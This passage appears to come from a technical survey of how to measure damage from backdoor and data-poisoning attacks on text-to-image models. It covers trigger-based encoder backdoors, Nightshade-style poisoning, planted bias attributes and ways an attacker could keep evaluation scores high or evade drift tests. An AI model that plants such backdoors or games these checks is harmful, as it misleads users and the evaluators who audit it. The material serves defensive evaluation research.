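To test whether S could be due to chance, they shuffled the two concepts 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled difference was larger. They also divided S by the pooled standard deviation of the association scores to get an effect size, for which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A positive S in the table ties the first concept to "pleasant" or "male".

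| Concepts | Attributes | S | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.492 | < 0.001 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.025 | −1.237 | 0.019 |
| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 1.113 | 0.003 |
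| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.003 | −0.099 | 0.442 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.026 | 0.639 | < 0.001 |

Four of the eight results are significant at the 5% level. The skin-colour test associated light skin with "unpleasant", the reverse of the familiar prejudice. All the values of S are tiny on the cosine scale, even for flowers and insects, where the effect size is very large. An evaluator who looked only at the raw cosines might easily dismiss them.

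Wang and colleagues also asked students to look at 20 neutral images for each of eight concepts and choose the closer attribute, with three students for each set. The rankings from the students and from the association scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wang and colleagues consider this good enough, but the students' choices and the test results disagreed for some concepts. The students chose "male" for 75% of science images and 30% of arts images, a wider gap than the 75% and 40% for careers and family. Yet of these two pairs, only careers and family differed significantly in the test. The students also chose "pleasant" for 90% of instrument images and 5% of weapon images, a contrast as strong as the one between flowers and insects, but the difference in the test was not significant.

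To adapt the test to an attack, an evaluator could let x be the attacked images and y the clean ones, generated from the same prompts. The evaluator should compare both with the same gloomy and cheerful examples, taken from the clean model because an attacked model might shift the examples too. S would then measure how far the attack moved the average image towards gloom. Wang and colleagues note that CLIP's image encoder may add biases of its own. Any bias that affects clean and attacked images equally would cancel out in the subtraction.

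### Gross disruption and a puzzling table

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of these scores when an attack ruins the picture. The attack changes three characters of a prompt and adds three more at the end, searching for those that move the prompt's CLIP embedding furthest from the original. It may turn "bicycle" into "bic)cle". The paper tests the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the short and long prompts of Du and colleagues, whose own attack appears below as Auto-Attack. PGD is another attack that uses the model's gradients.

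| Prompts | Attack | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 18.51 | 0.279 |
| Short | Auto-Attack | 30.09 | 0.269 |
| Short | CAHS-Attack | 118.92 | 0.149 |
| Long | None | 17.95 | 0.318 |
| Long | PGD | 15.90 | 0.325 |
| Long | Auto-Attack | 16.34 | 0.331 |
| Long | CAHS-Attack | 79.33 | 0.253 |

On short prompts, CAHS-Attack nearly halves the CLIP score and raises FID more than sixfold. Almost anyone would notice such damage without a subtle measure. On long prompts, PGD and Auto-Attack produce better CLIP and FID scores than no attack, even though Du and colleagues had found that Auto-Attack usually worked on long prompts.

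One possible explanation is the text used to compute the CLIP score. Xia and colleagues say that they compare images with "text prompts", but not whether these are the original prompts or the altered ones. The choice can change the score. For example, Du and colleagues got a feather in place of a salmon, and that image fits the altered prompt fairly well but the original one badly. If the table uses altered prompts, a score of 0.331 is compatible with a successful attack. If it uses the originals, the images match what the user wanted as well as before, at least as measured by CLIP, and the attack has probably failed.

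The same uncertainty affects the fall to 0.149. A garbled prompt may match almost any picture poorly, so scoring against it could produce a low number even if the picture were fine. The jump in FID doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so it is better evidence that the pictures changed. Evaluators who want to know whether users still get what they requested need to score against the original prompt, and should say so.

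Xia and colleagues report an FID of 16.34 for Auto-Attack on long prompts, but Du and colleagues had published 29.65. Xia and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their FIDs without an attack are identical to Du and colleagues', and so is their FID for Auto-Attack on short prompts, after rounding. With the value of 29.65, the attack makes FID worse, as one would expect. If the rows come from different runs, the gap of less than two points between 16.34 and the clean model's FID is very weak evidence about the attack's effect.

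FID also doesn't rank attacks by success rate. When Du and colleagues varied the number of search steps on long prompts, 100 steps gave the highest success rate, 81.2%, and the lowest FID. With 150 steps, the success rate fell to 67.2% and FID rose to 45.23.

The table also shows that CLIP similarities are not calibrated across prompts, a problem Chen and Zhu raise. Without an attack, the average similarity is 0.279 for short prompts and 0.318 for long ones. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore reject the clean model's average on short prompts but accept the averages of two attacks on long ones. For this reason, Chen and Zhu set no universal threshold and measure the change in CLIP score between paired images from the same prompt.

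### Shared networks and scores that attackers can influence

Xia and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and altered prompts. On short prompts, their attack lowered it from 1 to 0.185. But the attack searches for characters that minimise this similarity, so the drop shows that the search worked, not that the pictures changed. Du and colleagues' success rate is also circular, though less so, because they optimised their attack against the same CLIP classifier they used to count successes. CLIP may have misclassified some pictures that would look right to a person. A classifier not used in the attack would give a better measure.

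A related risk arises when the generator's text encoder comes from CLIP, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If CLIP confuses "a man chasing a dog" with "a dog chasing a man", the model may draw the wrong scene and still get a high CLIP score. Scoring with an unaltered copy of CLIP, as Chen and Zhu do, keeps a backdoor out of the scorer but doesn't remove this shared weakness. Comparing paired images with DINO avoids the problem, while DreamSim avoids it only partly because some of its embeddings come from CLIP and OpenCLIP.

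Attackers can also manipulate the measure itself. *BRICS* warns that FID may improve substantially without the pictures getting better, because of accidental or deliberate distortions that suit Inception's ImageNet features, and recommends reporting CLIP-FID as well. CLIP has weaknesses too. Xia and colleagues found that changing a handful of characters in a prompt, while keeping the words readable, can move its embedding a long way. An attacker with access to the weights could presumably train a model to change the mood of its pictures while keeping their CLIP scores high.

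Newer scores are trained directly on people's preferences. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* uses one of them, ImageReward, and cites experiments in which it matched human rankings better than FID or CLIP score. That makes it a better guide to whether people like a picture, but it may miss a change in meaning, because people may like a well-drawn picture of a gloomy student as much as one of a cheerful student.

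## Comparing a clean and an attacked model prompt by prompt

Paired generation lets an evaluator isolate the model's part in an image's score, by scoring both images in a pair and subtracting:

Δ(x) = score of the attacked image for prompt x − score of the clean image for prompt x

The score can be a CLIP score, a projection onto a direction such as gloom, or any other number that describes one image. Each prompt gives one difference, so the evaluator can see on which prompts the model changed and by how much.

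### Pairs, control prompts and null baselines

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) compared a faster image generator with a slower reference model under five seeds. Each model's CLIP score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 points, about as large as the gap between the models, yet the faster model scored 0.03 to 0.08 points higher under every seed. But *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that CLIPScore ranked generators differently from one seed to the next, even with 1,000 prompts, so repeating the comparison with several seeds is worthwhile.

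A consistent difference may still have little to do with the attack's target, which is why evaluators need control prompts. *SHIFT* (2026) gives an example from concept removal. Its method stops a generator from drawing Snoopy, and the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts (multiplied by 100) fell from 28.01 to 14.38. Scores for five concepts that the method was supposed to preserve, including Mickey and "dog", also fell, by 0.17 to 1.26. Most of these small drops would pass for noise on their own, but all five went the same way. Subtracting the controls gives the part of the change that is specific to the target:

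excess shift = average Δ over target prompts − average Δ over control prompts

For Snoopy this is −13.63 − (−0.60) = −13.03.

The evaluator also needs a null baseline, which is the value the measure takes when nobody has attacked the model. Running the clean model twice with the same seed doesn't help because the images are identical. One alternative is to change the seed. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, generated two sets of images with one unmodified model and different seeds, and used the distance between the sets as a lower bound for measures such as KID. For paired images, changing the seed gives something closer to an upper bound. If attacked images differ from their clean partners as much as two clean images with different seeds do, the pairs have little in common except the prompt.

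Harmless fine-tuning is a more demanding baseline, since any training changes a model somewhat. Laria and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each of ten new concepts, such as a particular lamp or dog, using five images per concept. They then ran 10,000 prompts from real users through the original and fine-tuned models with matched seeds. Few of the prompts were related to the new concepts, but many images changed, and some no longer fitted their prompts. Images changed more when the prompt was close to the new concept. A model that has changed most near one concept may therefore have been harmlessly fine-tuned on it rather than attacked.

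One harmless copy may not be enough, because results also vary with the training seed. For the generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026), FID typically varied by about 1.3% between copies trained with different seeds and about 0.4% between sets of images from a single copy. A baseline that only resamples images would therefore be too narrow to support claims about an attack method in general. Those claims need several attacked copies and several harmless ones.

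### How averaging dilutes the damage

Suppose an attack lowers the CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.20 on 1% of prompts and leaves the rest alone. The overall average becomes

0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.299.

In *SHIFT*, the clean model's scores varied more than this between seeds for every concept, with standard deviations of at least 0.0024 on the same scale. An evaluator who tested only prompts from the affected 1% would see the full drop of 0.10.

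*Nightshade* (2023) poisons training data so that a word such as "dog" produces images of something else, and the damage spreads to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". The table gives the paper's figures for how often CLIP classified an image from a poisoned SDXL model as the wrong concept, after training on 100 poisoned samples. Distance is measured between the concepts' text embeddings.

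| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

Weighting each row by its number of concepts gives an overall rate of about 6%. Clean models had error rates of up to 8% in the paper's main tests, so the average would not raise suspicion, even though the model fails most of the time on 19 concepts.

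Averages can also hide the effects of changes not meant as attacks. In the 2024 study by Laria and colleagues, customisation lowered the models' average accuracy in recognising flowers from 50.0% to 46.6%, but accuracy on the worst-affected kind of flower fell by 64 points. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that FID and KID could stay flat while individual classes lost up to 18.9 points.

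### What SEMAD measures

Chen and Zhu argue that dilution explains why earlier studies of backdoors saw so little damage on ordinary prompts. Their framework, SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift), therefore concentrates on prompts close to the attack's target, leaving out the trigger. For each prompt, the Semantic Drift Score compares the embeddings from the clean text encoder f and the attacked encoder f′:

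SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f(x), f′(x))

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), which introduced the main attack that Chen and Zhu test, had already averaged the same cosine over 10,000 ordinary captions. The average was 0.98, equivalent to a mean SDS of 0.02. But the attack trains the encoder to keep this cosine high on ordinary captions while it learns the backdoor, so a high average partly shows that the training worked. When Struppek and colleagues removed that part of the training objective, the cosine fell to 0.27. SEMAD's contribution is to apply the measure to selected groups of prompts.

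For the images, Chen and Zhu use the change in CLIP score between paired generations:

Δs(x) = s(x, attacked image) − s(x, clean image)

where s is the similarity between the prompt and the image according to an unaltered copy of CLIP. A negative value means that the attacked image fits its prompt less well. This is a sensible test when the prompt requests a black-and-white photo and the model may return a colour one. For a change of mood that the prompt doesn't mention, the paired design would need a different score in place of s.

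SEMAD also includes two measures of how the drift is arranged around the target. Chen and Zhu reason that the attack has two competing goals, to pull prompts with the trigger towards the target and to keep ordinary prompts where they were. They expect the target itself to move little while the prompts around it are distorted. If Δf(x) = f′(x) − f(x) is the drift of a prompt, they approximate the drift near a prompt x₀ as

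Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J·δ

where δ is a small step to a neighbouring prompt and the matrix J describes how the drift changes along that step. They estimate the strength of this effect with a local sensitivity ratio:

g(x₀) = average of ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / (‖f(xᵢ) − f(x₀)‖ + ε)

The average runs over neighbours xᵢ of x₀, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a prompt drifts by (0.1, 0) and a neighbour at distance 1 drifts by (0.4, 0.4). The drifts differ by (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. If both had drifted by (0.4, 0.4), the ratio would be 0. The ratio therefore measures how unevenly an area drifts, and SDS is still needed to show whether it has drifted at all.

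The last measure is the share of variance in the top directions. For each neighbour, Chen and Zhu subtract the drift of x₀ from the neighbour's drift and put the results in the rows of a matrix. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, in descending order, then

share in the top k directions = (s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

With singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the top two directions account for 13/15, or 87%, of the variance. A high share means the neighbours' drifts differ from the central prompt's mostly along a few directions.

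Both measures were higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls. That fits the theory, but the sensitivity ratio could also be higher because the black-and-white neighbours are more alike. They include "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo", which are almost the same phrase, while the controls include "portrait photo" and "close-up photo", which mean different things. If the clean embeddings of the black-and-white phrases are closer together, the denominator is smaller and the ratio rises even when the drift is no more uneven. Reporting the numerator separately would show whether the drift is more uneven.

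### Drift near black-and-white, blur and dog

For the style tests, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman", "a car" and "a lake", with each of six phrases for the target style, such as "grayscale photo", to make 120 target-relevant prompts. They combined the same subjects with six neutral phrases, such as "studio photo", to make 120 control prompts. For an attack aimed at the concept "dog", they instead combined 20 dog-related subjects, such as "a puppy" and "a husky", with the neutral phrases.

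The attacked encoders moved the target-relevant prompts further than the controls in all three cases. The mean SDS of the target-relevant prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls for black-and-white, 3.17 times for blur and 1.50 times for dog. These ratios don't show the size of the drift. For example, means of 0.0943 and 0.01 give the same ratio as means of 0.943 and 0.1. The target-relevant scores also had long upper tails, so some prompts moved much further than the average.

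The images' CLIP scores fell on black-and-white prompts and stayed close to their clean values on controls. Chen and Zhu saw a similar fall on cat prompts in their version of the Nightshade attack, for which they trained a model on 100 mislabelled pet photos. (The original Nightshade paper treats plain mislabelling as a weaker attack than Nightshade.) They also found drift around the target of a backdoor in an image encoder trained on ImageNet photos, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to image generators. In that experiment, however, they first rotated one embedding space to match the other, choosing the rotation that best aligned unrelated control images. If they then measured drift on those same images, the rotation would have made the controls' drift look smaller.

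As a null baseline, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned the clean encoder on ordinary captioned images and tested it on general prompts. This helps to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning of any kind lowers the scores. It doesn't show how harmless training on black-and-white photos would affect results for black-and-white prompts, and the customisation experiments of Laria and colleagues suggest that the effect could be quite large. Testing this would be the best way to separate the backdoor's effect from the effect of training on the topic.

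### How large the drop is

To compare the changes in CLIP score, Chen and Zhu use Welch's t-test, which tests whether two groups have different averages without assuming that they have the same spread:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average changes for target-relevant and control prompts, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. For black-and-white, t was −3.61 (p < 0.001).

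A large t can come from a large difference or from many prompts. A standardised effect, like the effect size in T2IAT, doesn't grow with the number of prompts. If each group has 120 prompts with one score each, its size is

3.61 × √(2/120) ≈ 0.47,

just below the usual mark for a medium effect. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen black-and-white prompt would lose more than a randomly chosen control about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

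Chen and Zhu also say the change in CLIP score reached −0.10, a drop of 33.4%. This is almost certainly an extreme value, and the average drop is probably much smaller. An average difference of 0.10 would give an effect of 0.47 only if the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is implausible when CLIP similarities mostly lie between 0 and 0.4. If the standard deviation were 0.03, for example, the average difference would be about 0.014, or roughly 5% of a score of 0.30.

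The p-value also needs caution because the 120 prompts in a group share 20 subjects and six phrases, so they are not independent observations, as the test assumes. If "monochrome photo" fails for one subject, it may fail for most. Because both groups use the same subjects, an evaluator could average over the phrases and compare the groups subject by subject. A test on one attacked encoder also can't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the attack again.

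Chen and Zhu contrast their result with a small drop, from about 0.30 to 0.28, that they attribute to Struppek and colleagues. But the CLIP score in that earlier paper compares images from prompts containing the trigger with the attacker's target description, and 0.30 is the clean model's score when prompted directly with that description. The score measures how well the attack works, not how much it damages the model's output on ordinary prompts.

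### Whether the dog attack has a damaged tail

The test found no significant difference for the dog attack (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). The positive t means that dog prompts did very slightly better than controls on average. Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that a few prompts failed severely, which the average does not show. They support this with the lower quantiles of the change in CLIP score, such as the 5% quantile, below which the worst 5% of prompts fall.

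| Group | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog prompts | −0.0415 | −0.0261 | −0.0185 |
| Control prompts | −0.0423 | −0.0229 | −0.0126 |
| Dog minus control | 0.0008 | −0.0032 | −0.0059 |

Looking at the tail is useful because an attack that ruined only a few prompts might not move the average much. But these figures don't show that the attack had this effect. Dog prompts do slightly worse at 10% and 5%, while at 1%, where severe failures should be clearest, the controls do slightly worse. With 120 prompts in a group, the 5% quantile depends on about six of them and the 1% quantile on one or two. The paper gives no test or margin of error for the gaps. An evaluator could test them by repeatedly shuffling the prompts between the two groups and recording how often gaps this large appear.

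The control prompts may also have included some of the target prompts, because "a dog" is one of the 20 subjects in the paper's general pool. If Chen and Zhu used that pool unchanged as the control for the dog attack, six of the 120 control prompts asked for a dog, and damage to those prompts would have made the controls look worse. The result also doesn't prove that the dog prompts are unharmed, because a t-test with two groups of 120 has about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.36 and would often miss smaller ones.

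### An attack that trains a single token

The damage to neighbouring prompts depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) adapts methods that teach a model a new object from a few images, but uses mismatched images. In the version that Chen and Zhu tested, the attacker trains only the embedding of one placeholder token and freezes the rest of the text encoder. The changes in CLIP score for black-and-white prompts largely overlapped with those for controls, and both stayed close to zero.

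This is expected, because a prompt without the token passes through the same encoder as before, so its embedding doesn't change and the same seed should produce the same image. Chen and Zhu found a few prompts whose scores fell, which they interpret as sparse damage. If those prompts lacked the token, something else must have lowered their scores, perhaps a difference between the two runs. The outliers would then show how much the measurement varies without any damage and could serve as another null baseline.

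### Why removing the trigger may not repair the encoder

*T2IShield* (2024) describes a defence that finds the trigger and edits the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty prompt. The paper tests two editing methods, UCE and Refact, on 16 triggers. It reports attack success rate and also uses CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the repaired model's images are to images from the same prompts without the trigger.

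| Repair | Attack success rate | Similarity to the benign images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| UCE | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Refact | 0.01 | 0.85 |

UCE prevents most of the attacks but leaves the images about as far from normal as before. For all eight look-alike letters used as triggers, it reduced the success rate to 0, but the similarity was only 0.47 to 0.58. An evaluator who relied on attack success rate would have considered those triggers fixed.

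These tests use only prompts that contained a trigger, so they can't detect damage to images from other prompts. If the benign reference images come from the attacked model, they will also include any damage that occurs without the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) avoids this by comparing the output of repaired models with images that the model generated before it was poisoned.

Chen and Zhu argue that erasing a trigger changes how the encoder handles that token and little else, so a prompt without the trigger would keep its distorted embedding after the repair. They don't measure drift in a repaired model. UCE edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which take the prompt's vectors as input, and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The embedding therefore stays distorted and SDS can't change, although the images might. Refact edits the text encoder, so it could reduce the drift or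 add to it. Running the 240 style prompts through a repaired model would show whether the drift remains.

Chen and Zhu suggest repairing the attacked encoder by training it to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. But anyone who has the clean encoder could use that instead, at least when the attack changed nothing else.

### What the comparison requires

All of SEMAD's measures share this need for a clean reference model, which may not exist if the developer trained the model privately. SDS and the two geometric measures also need access to the encoders, so an outsider who can only send prompts to an online service could at most compare images, and only if the service accepts a seed. The evaluator must also know or guess the attack's target to write prompts close to it. An attacker who expected such a test could add those prompts to the part of the training that keeps ordinary embeddings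 from shifting.

The experiments on Rickrolling use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with one text encoder. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on the text encoder mostly targeted models of this kind, while Stable Diffusion 3 has three encoders. Each encoder would have its own SDS, and a large drift in one might barely change the picture if the other two still encode the prompt correctly.

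Even with one encoder, drift in the embedding may not change the image. The dog attack moved dog prompts 1.5 times as far as controls, but the test on CLIP scores showed no difference. Some changes in the embedding may have no effect on the denoiser's output, or the CLIP scores may not have captured changes in the images. Conversely, a backdoor in the denoiser, or a module inserted after the text encoder like that of Huang and colleagues, can alter every image while SDS stays at exactly 0.

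## Detectors and judge models for a concept named in advance

CLIP scores are little help when an attack adds something that isn't in the prompt. An evaluator who suspects what was added can look for it directly with a concept detector, a model that estimates whether, or how strongly, a concept is present in an image. The evaluator runs the detector on images from the clean model and the attacked one, then compares the results. The comparison depends on the detector's accuracy, and it can be badly misleading if the detector makes different mistakes on the two sets.

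### What each detector returns

A classifier learns one distinction, such as smiling or not smiling, from labelled pictures. It returns a probability, and the evaluator usually counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. Its errors come largely from its training examples. If most old people in those pictures had white hair, it may mistake a young person with white hair for an old one. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) deals with such errors in studies of how evenly a generator represents different groups. Its method, CLEAM, adjusts the measured share of each group without improving the classifier.

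An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. It can count hats and show whether a hat is on someone's head or on a shelf. It may miss small or half-hidden objects, and the count depends on the confidence score the evaluator requires. Many detectors also recognize only a fixed list of objects, which might include "hat" but not "top hat". Detectors can't find a quality such as gloom, because it has no outline to draw a box around.

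CLIP can serve as a detector for any phrase. The evaluator embeds the picture x and two competing descriptions, a and b, and converts the cosines into a probability:

P(a) = exp(κ cos(x, a)) / [exp(κ cos(x, a)) + exp(κ cos(x, b))]

κ controls how sharply the probability responds to a difference between the two cosines, and 100 is a common value. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.26 with "a man in a top hat" and 0.24 with "a bareheaded man". With κ = 100, the probability of a top hat is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, from a gap of only 0.02. A small rewording of either phrase could close that gap. The two probabilities must also add up to 1, so a man in a baseball cap has to count as one or the other.

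A question-answering model is the most flexible option because each new concept needs only a new question. But its answer may depend on how the question is worded, and software still has to convert the text of the answer into a yes or a no. *AutoDebias* requests a bare "yes" or "no" and sorts the replies by string matching and a list of synonyms, so an unexpected reply could be misclassified.

A judge model that compares two pictures needs no threshold, but the order of the pictures can affect its choice.

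### Bias rates with and without the attack

Naseh and colleagues, who first described their attack in 2024, measured it with a question-answering model. To make the poisoned data, they had GPT-4 write prompts that contained both trigger words and the attribute they wanted to plant. Midjourney generated the pictures, and the researchers deleted the attribute from the captions. They discarded any picture whose CLIP similarity to its caption was below 0.3, a common filter for training data. Each attack used 400 poisoned pairs, which cost $12 to $18 to make, and 800 harmless pairs with only one trigger word.

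Their main measure is the bias rate, the share of generated images that contain a stated attribute:

bias rate = images with the attribute / all images

For the attacked model, this is an attack success rate. The same calculation on the clean model measures any tendency it already had to generate the concept. The judge, LLaVA 1.5 (2023), answered short questions such as "Do you see a top hat?"

Naseh and colleagues first tested one prompt per attack with 1,000 seeds, and 74.3% of the images for "Einstein writing a letter" contained a top hat. Their fuller test used 300 prompts for each pair of triggers, split evenly among short, medium and long, with 20 images per prompt. Only 47.4% of these 6,000 images contained a top hat, so the bias rate depends on the prompts as well as the model.

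The table gives the results of the fuller test. The first three attacks were on SDXL and the other three on Stable Diffusion 2. The last three columns are calculated from the two rates.

| Triggers | Planted attribute | Attacked | Clean | Difference in points | Ratio | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, writing | Bald man in a red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% | 52.6 | 5.4 | 60% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% | 43.9% | 24.9 | 1.6 | 44% |
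| Professor, cinematic | Woman | 68.5% | 8.6% | 59.9 | 8.0 | 66% |
| President, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% | 36.7 | 3.7 | 42% |
| Doctor, reading | Dark skin | 80.8% | 18.2% | 62.6 | 4.4 | 77% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% | 40.5 | 6.9 | 44% |

On prompts with both triggers, the attacked model's average CLIP score was within 0.1 of the clean model's in all six cases. Typical scores are about 20. For the president, the average was 19.7 for the attacked model and 19.8 for the clean one.

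Naseh and colleagues summarise the effect as a four- to eightfold increase, but ratios treat the attack on age unfairly. With a clean rate of 43.9%, even a perfect attack could not have multiplied the rate by more than 2.3. The difference in points has the same problem, because only 56.1 points were available. Dividing by the room that was left gives the excess over the clean rate:

excess = (attacked rate − clean rate) / (1 − clean rate)

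For the president this is (0.646 − 0.120) / 0.880, or about 60%. For the old diners it is (0.688 − 0.439) / 0.561, or about 44%. The attack on age has the smallest difference in the table, but by this measure it did about as well as the top hat attack and slightly better than the yellow wall attack.

The excess estimates how often the attack added the attribute to a picture that would otherwise have lacked it. This estimate is too low if the attack also removes the attribute from some pictures, so an evaluator with matched seeds would do better to count both additions and removals.

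The bias rate can also reveal damage on prompts where the attack should be inactive. On prompts with "professor" but not "cinematic", the attacked model drew a woman in 59.7% of images, compared with 14.7% for the clean model. On prompts with neither word, the rates were 7.0% for the attacked model and 6.4% for the clean one. Chen and Zhu look for this spillover with embeddings, but once the attribute is known, counting the images that show it is simpler and easier to interpret.

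### A check in which the errors cancelled

All these rates come from LLaVA's answers, so Naseh and colleagues compared the model with people on 500 images for the race attack and for the top hat. For race, people detected dark skin in 89.0% of the images and LLaVA in 87.4%, and their answers matched on 97.6% of individual images. For the top hat, their answers matched on only 90.4% of individual images, even though both detected the hat in 73.4% of them overall.

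These percentages mean that people saw a top hat in 367 of the 500 images and LLaVA reported one in the same number. Their answers differed on 48 images. Since the totals are equal, LLaVA must have missed the hat in 24 images and reported one in 24 where people saw none.

| | LLaVA answers yes | LLaVA answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see a top hat | 343 | 24 | 367 |
| People see none | 24 | 109 | 133 |

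The judge's sensitivity, the share of real hats it finds, is 343/367, or about 93%. Its specificity, the share of hatless pictures it correctly rejects, is 109/133, or about 82%. For race, sensitivity is about 98% and specificity is about 96%, although the specificity figure is based on only 55 images.

Equal totals at 73.4% don't mean that the judge will get the total right elsewhere. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the expected reading as

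p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With the figures for the top hat, a true rate of 73.4% gives a reading of 73.4%. But a true rate of 40% would give 48%, and a model that never drew a top hat would still appear to draw one in 18% of its images. The reading is too high below 73.4% and too low above it. Since the purpose of a bias rate is to compare a model that has the attribute often with one that has it seldom, a check at a single rate is not enough.

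### Correcting for detector error

Solving the equation for θ gives the standard correction, which Lee and colleagues take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction changes the results for race only a little. It raises the attacked model's rate from 80.8% to 82% and lowers the clean model's from 18.2% to 15%. For the top hat, it lowers the attacked model's rate from 47.4% to (0.474 + 0.820 − 1) / (0.935 + 0.820 − 1), or about 39%.

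The correction also makes the result less certain, because people labelled only a few hundred images. With n test images, m₁ labelled images that have the attribute and m₀ that lack it, the variance is

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

If the judge were perfect and the images independent, 6,000 images would put the attacked model's rate between about 46% and 49%. With the judge's errors included, Lee and colleagues' confidence interval runs from about 32% to 44%. Generating more images would hardly narrow it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 133 hatless images, so further labelling should focus on images without the attribute. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the mix of images to label in this way, after a small pilot to estimate the judge's two error rates.

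The correction fails on the clean model, where a reading of 6.9% gives (0.069 + 0.820 − 1) / 0.754, or about −15%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate turns negative whenever the reading is below the false positive rate. A judge that wrongly reports a top hat in 18% of hatless pictures can't report one in only 6.9% of a large set, so its specificity on the clean images must be at least about 93%. Chance doesn't explain the difference from the measured 82%, since 109 correct answers out of 133 are compatible with a specificity of roughly 75% to 88%.

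So LLaVA seems to have made more false positives on the images in the check than on clean ones. One possible reason is that the attacked model often drew the wrong kind of tall hat, which people rejected and LLaVA accepted, whereas the clean model mostly drew Einstein bareheaded. Looking at the 24 false positives would show whether this is right.

This affects the comparison between the models. If the sensitivity is 93% for both and the attacked model's true rate is 39%, the clean model's true rate is between 0 and 7.4%, depending on the specificity, so the models differ by 32 to 39 points. The raw readings give a difference of 40.5 points. Correcting them with a specificity of 82% for both models gives 54 points, a larger error than leaving them uncorrected.

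Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this mistake in judges of text. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of positive cases changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler examines what happens when those rates change. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Any mismatch between the two models' error rates biases the comparison, and the bias grows as J shrinks.

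In one real case, the language model Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions, with a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using the same error rates for both could make the corrected biology comparison favour the wrong model with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval far from zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove they are safe.

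An alternative that held up better in Fiedler's simulations, PPI++, starts from people's labels for a sample of one model's outputs:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

The factor λ reduces the influence of an unreliable judge. Each model needs its own labelled sample, which is more work but avoids applying one model's error rates to another. A study like that of Naseh and colleagues would need labels for a few hundred clean images as well as attacked ones.

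### Three judges with different bias rates

*AutoDebias* gives a sense of how much the choice of judge can matter. It reports bias rates from three judge models for each of 17 planted attributes, both for the attacked Stable Diffusion 2 and after several repair methods, including UCE, which edits the denoiser.

| Images | Qwen-2.5-VL | LLaMA-3.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, average of 17 attributes | 86.6% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
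| After UCE, average of 17 attributes | 58.9% | 31.5% | 39.9% |
| After UCE, race | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| After UCE, gender | 55.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| After UCE, red glasses | 91.7% | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| After UCE, bald head | 97.0% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| After UCE, Nike T-shirt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

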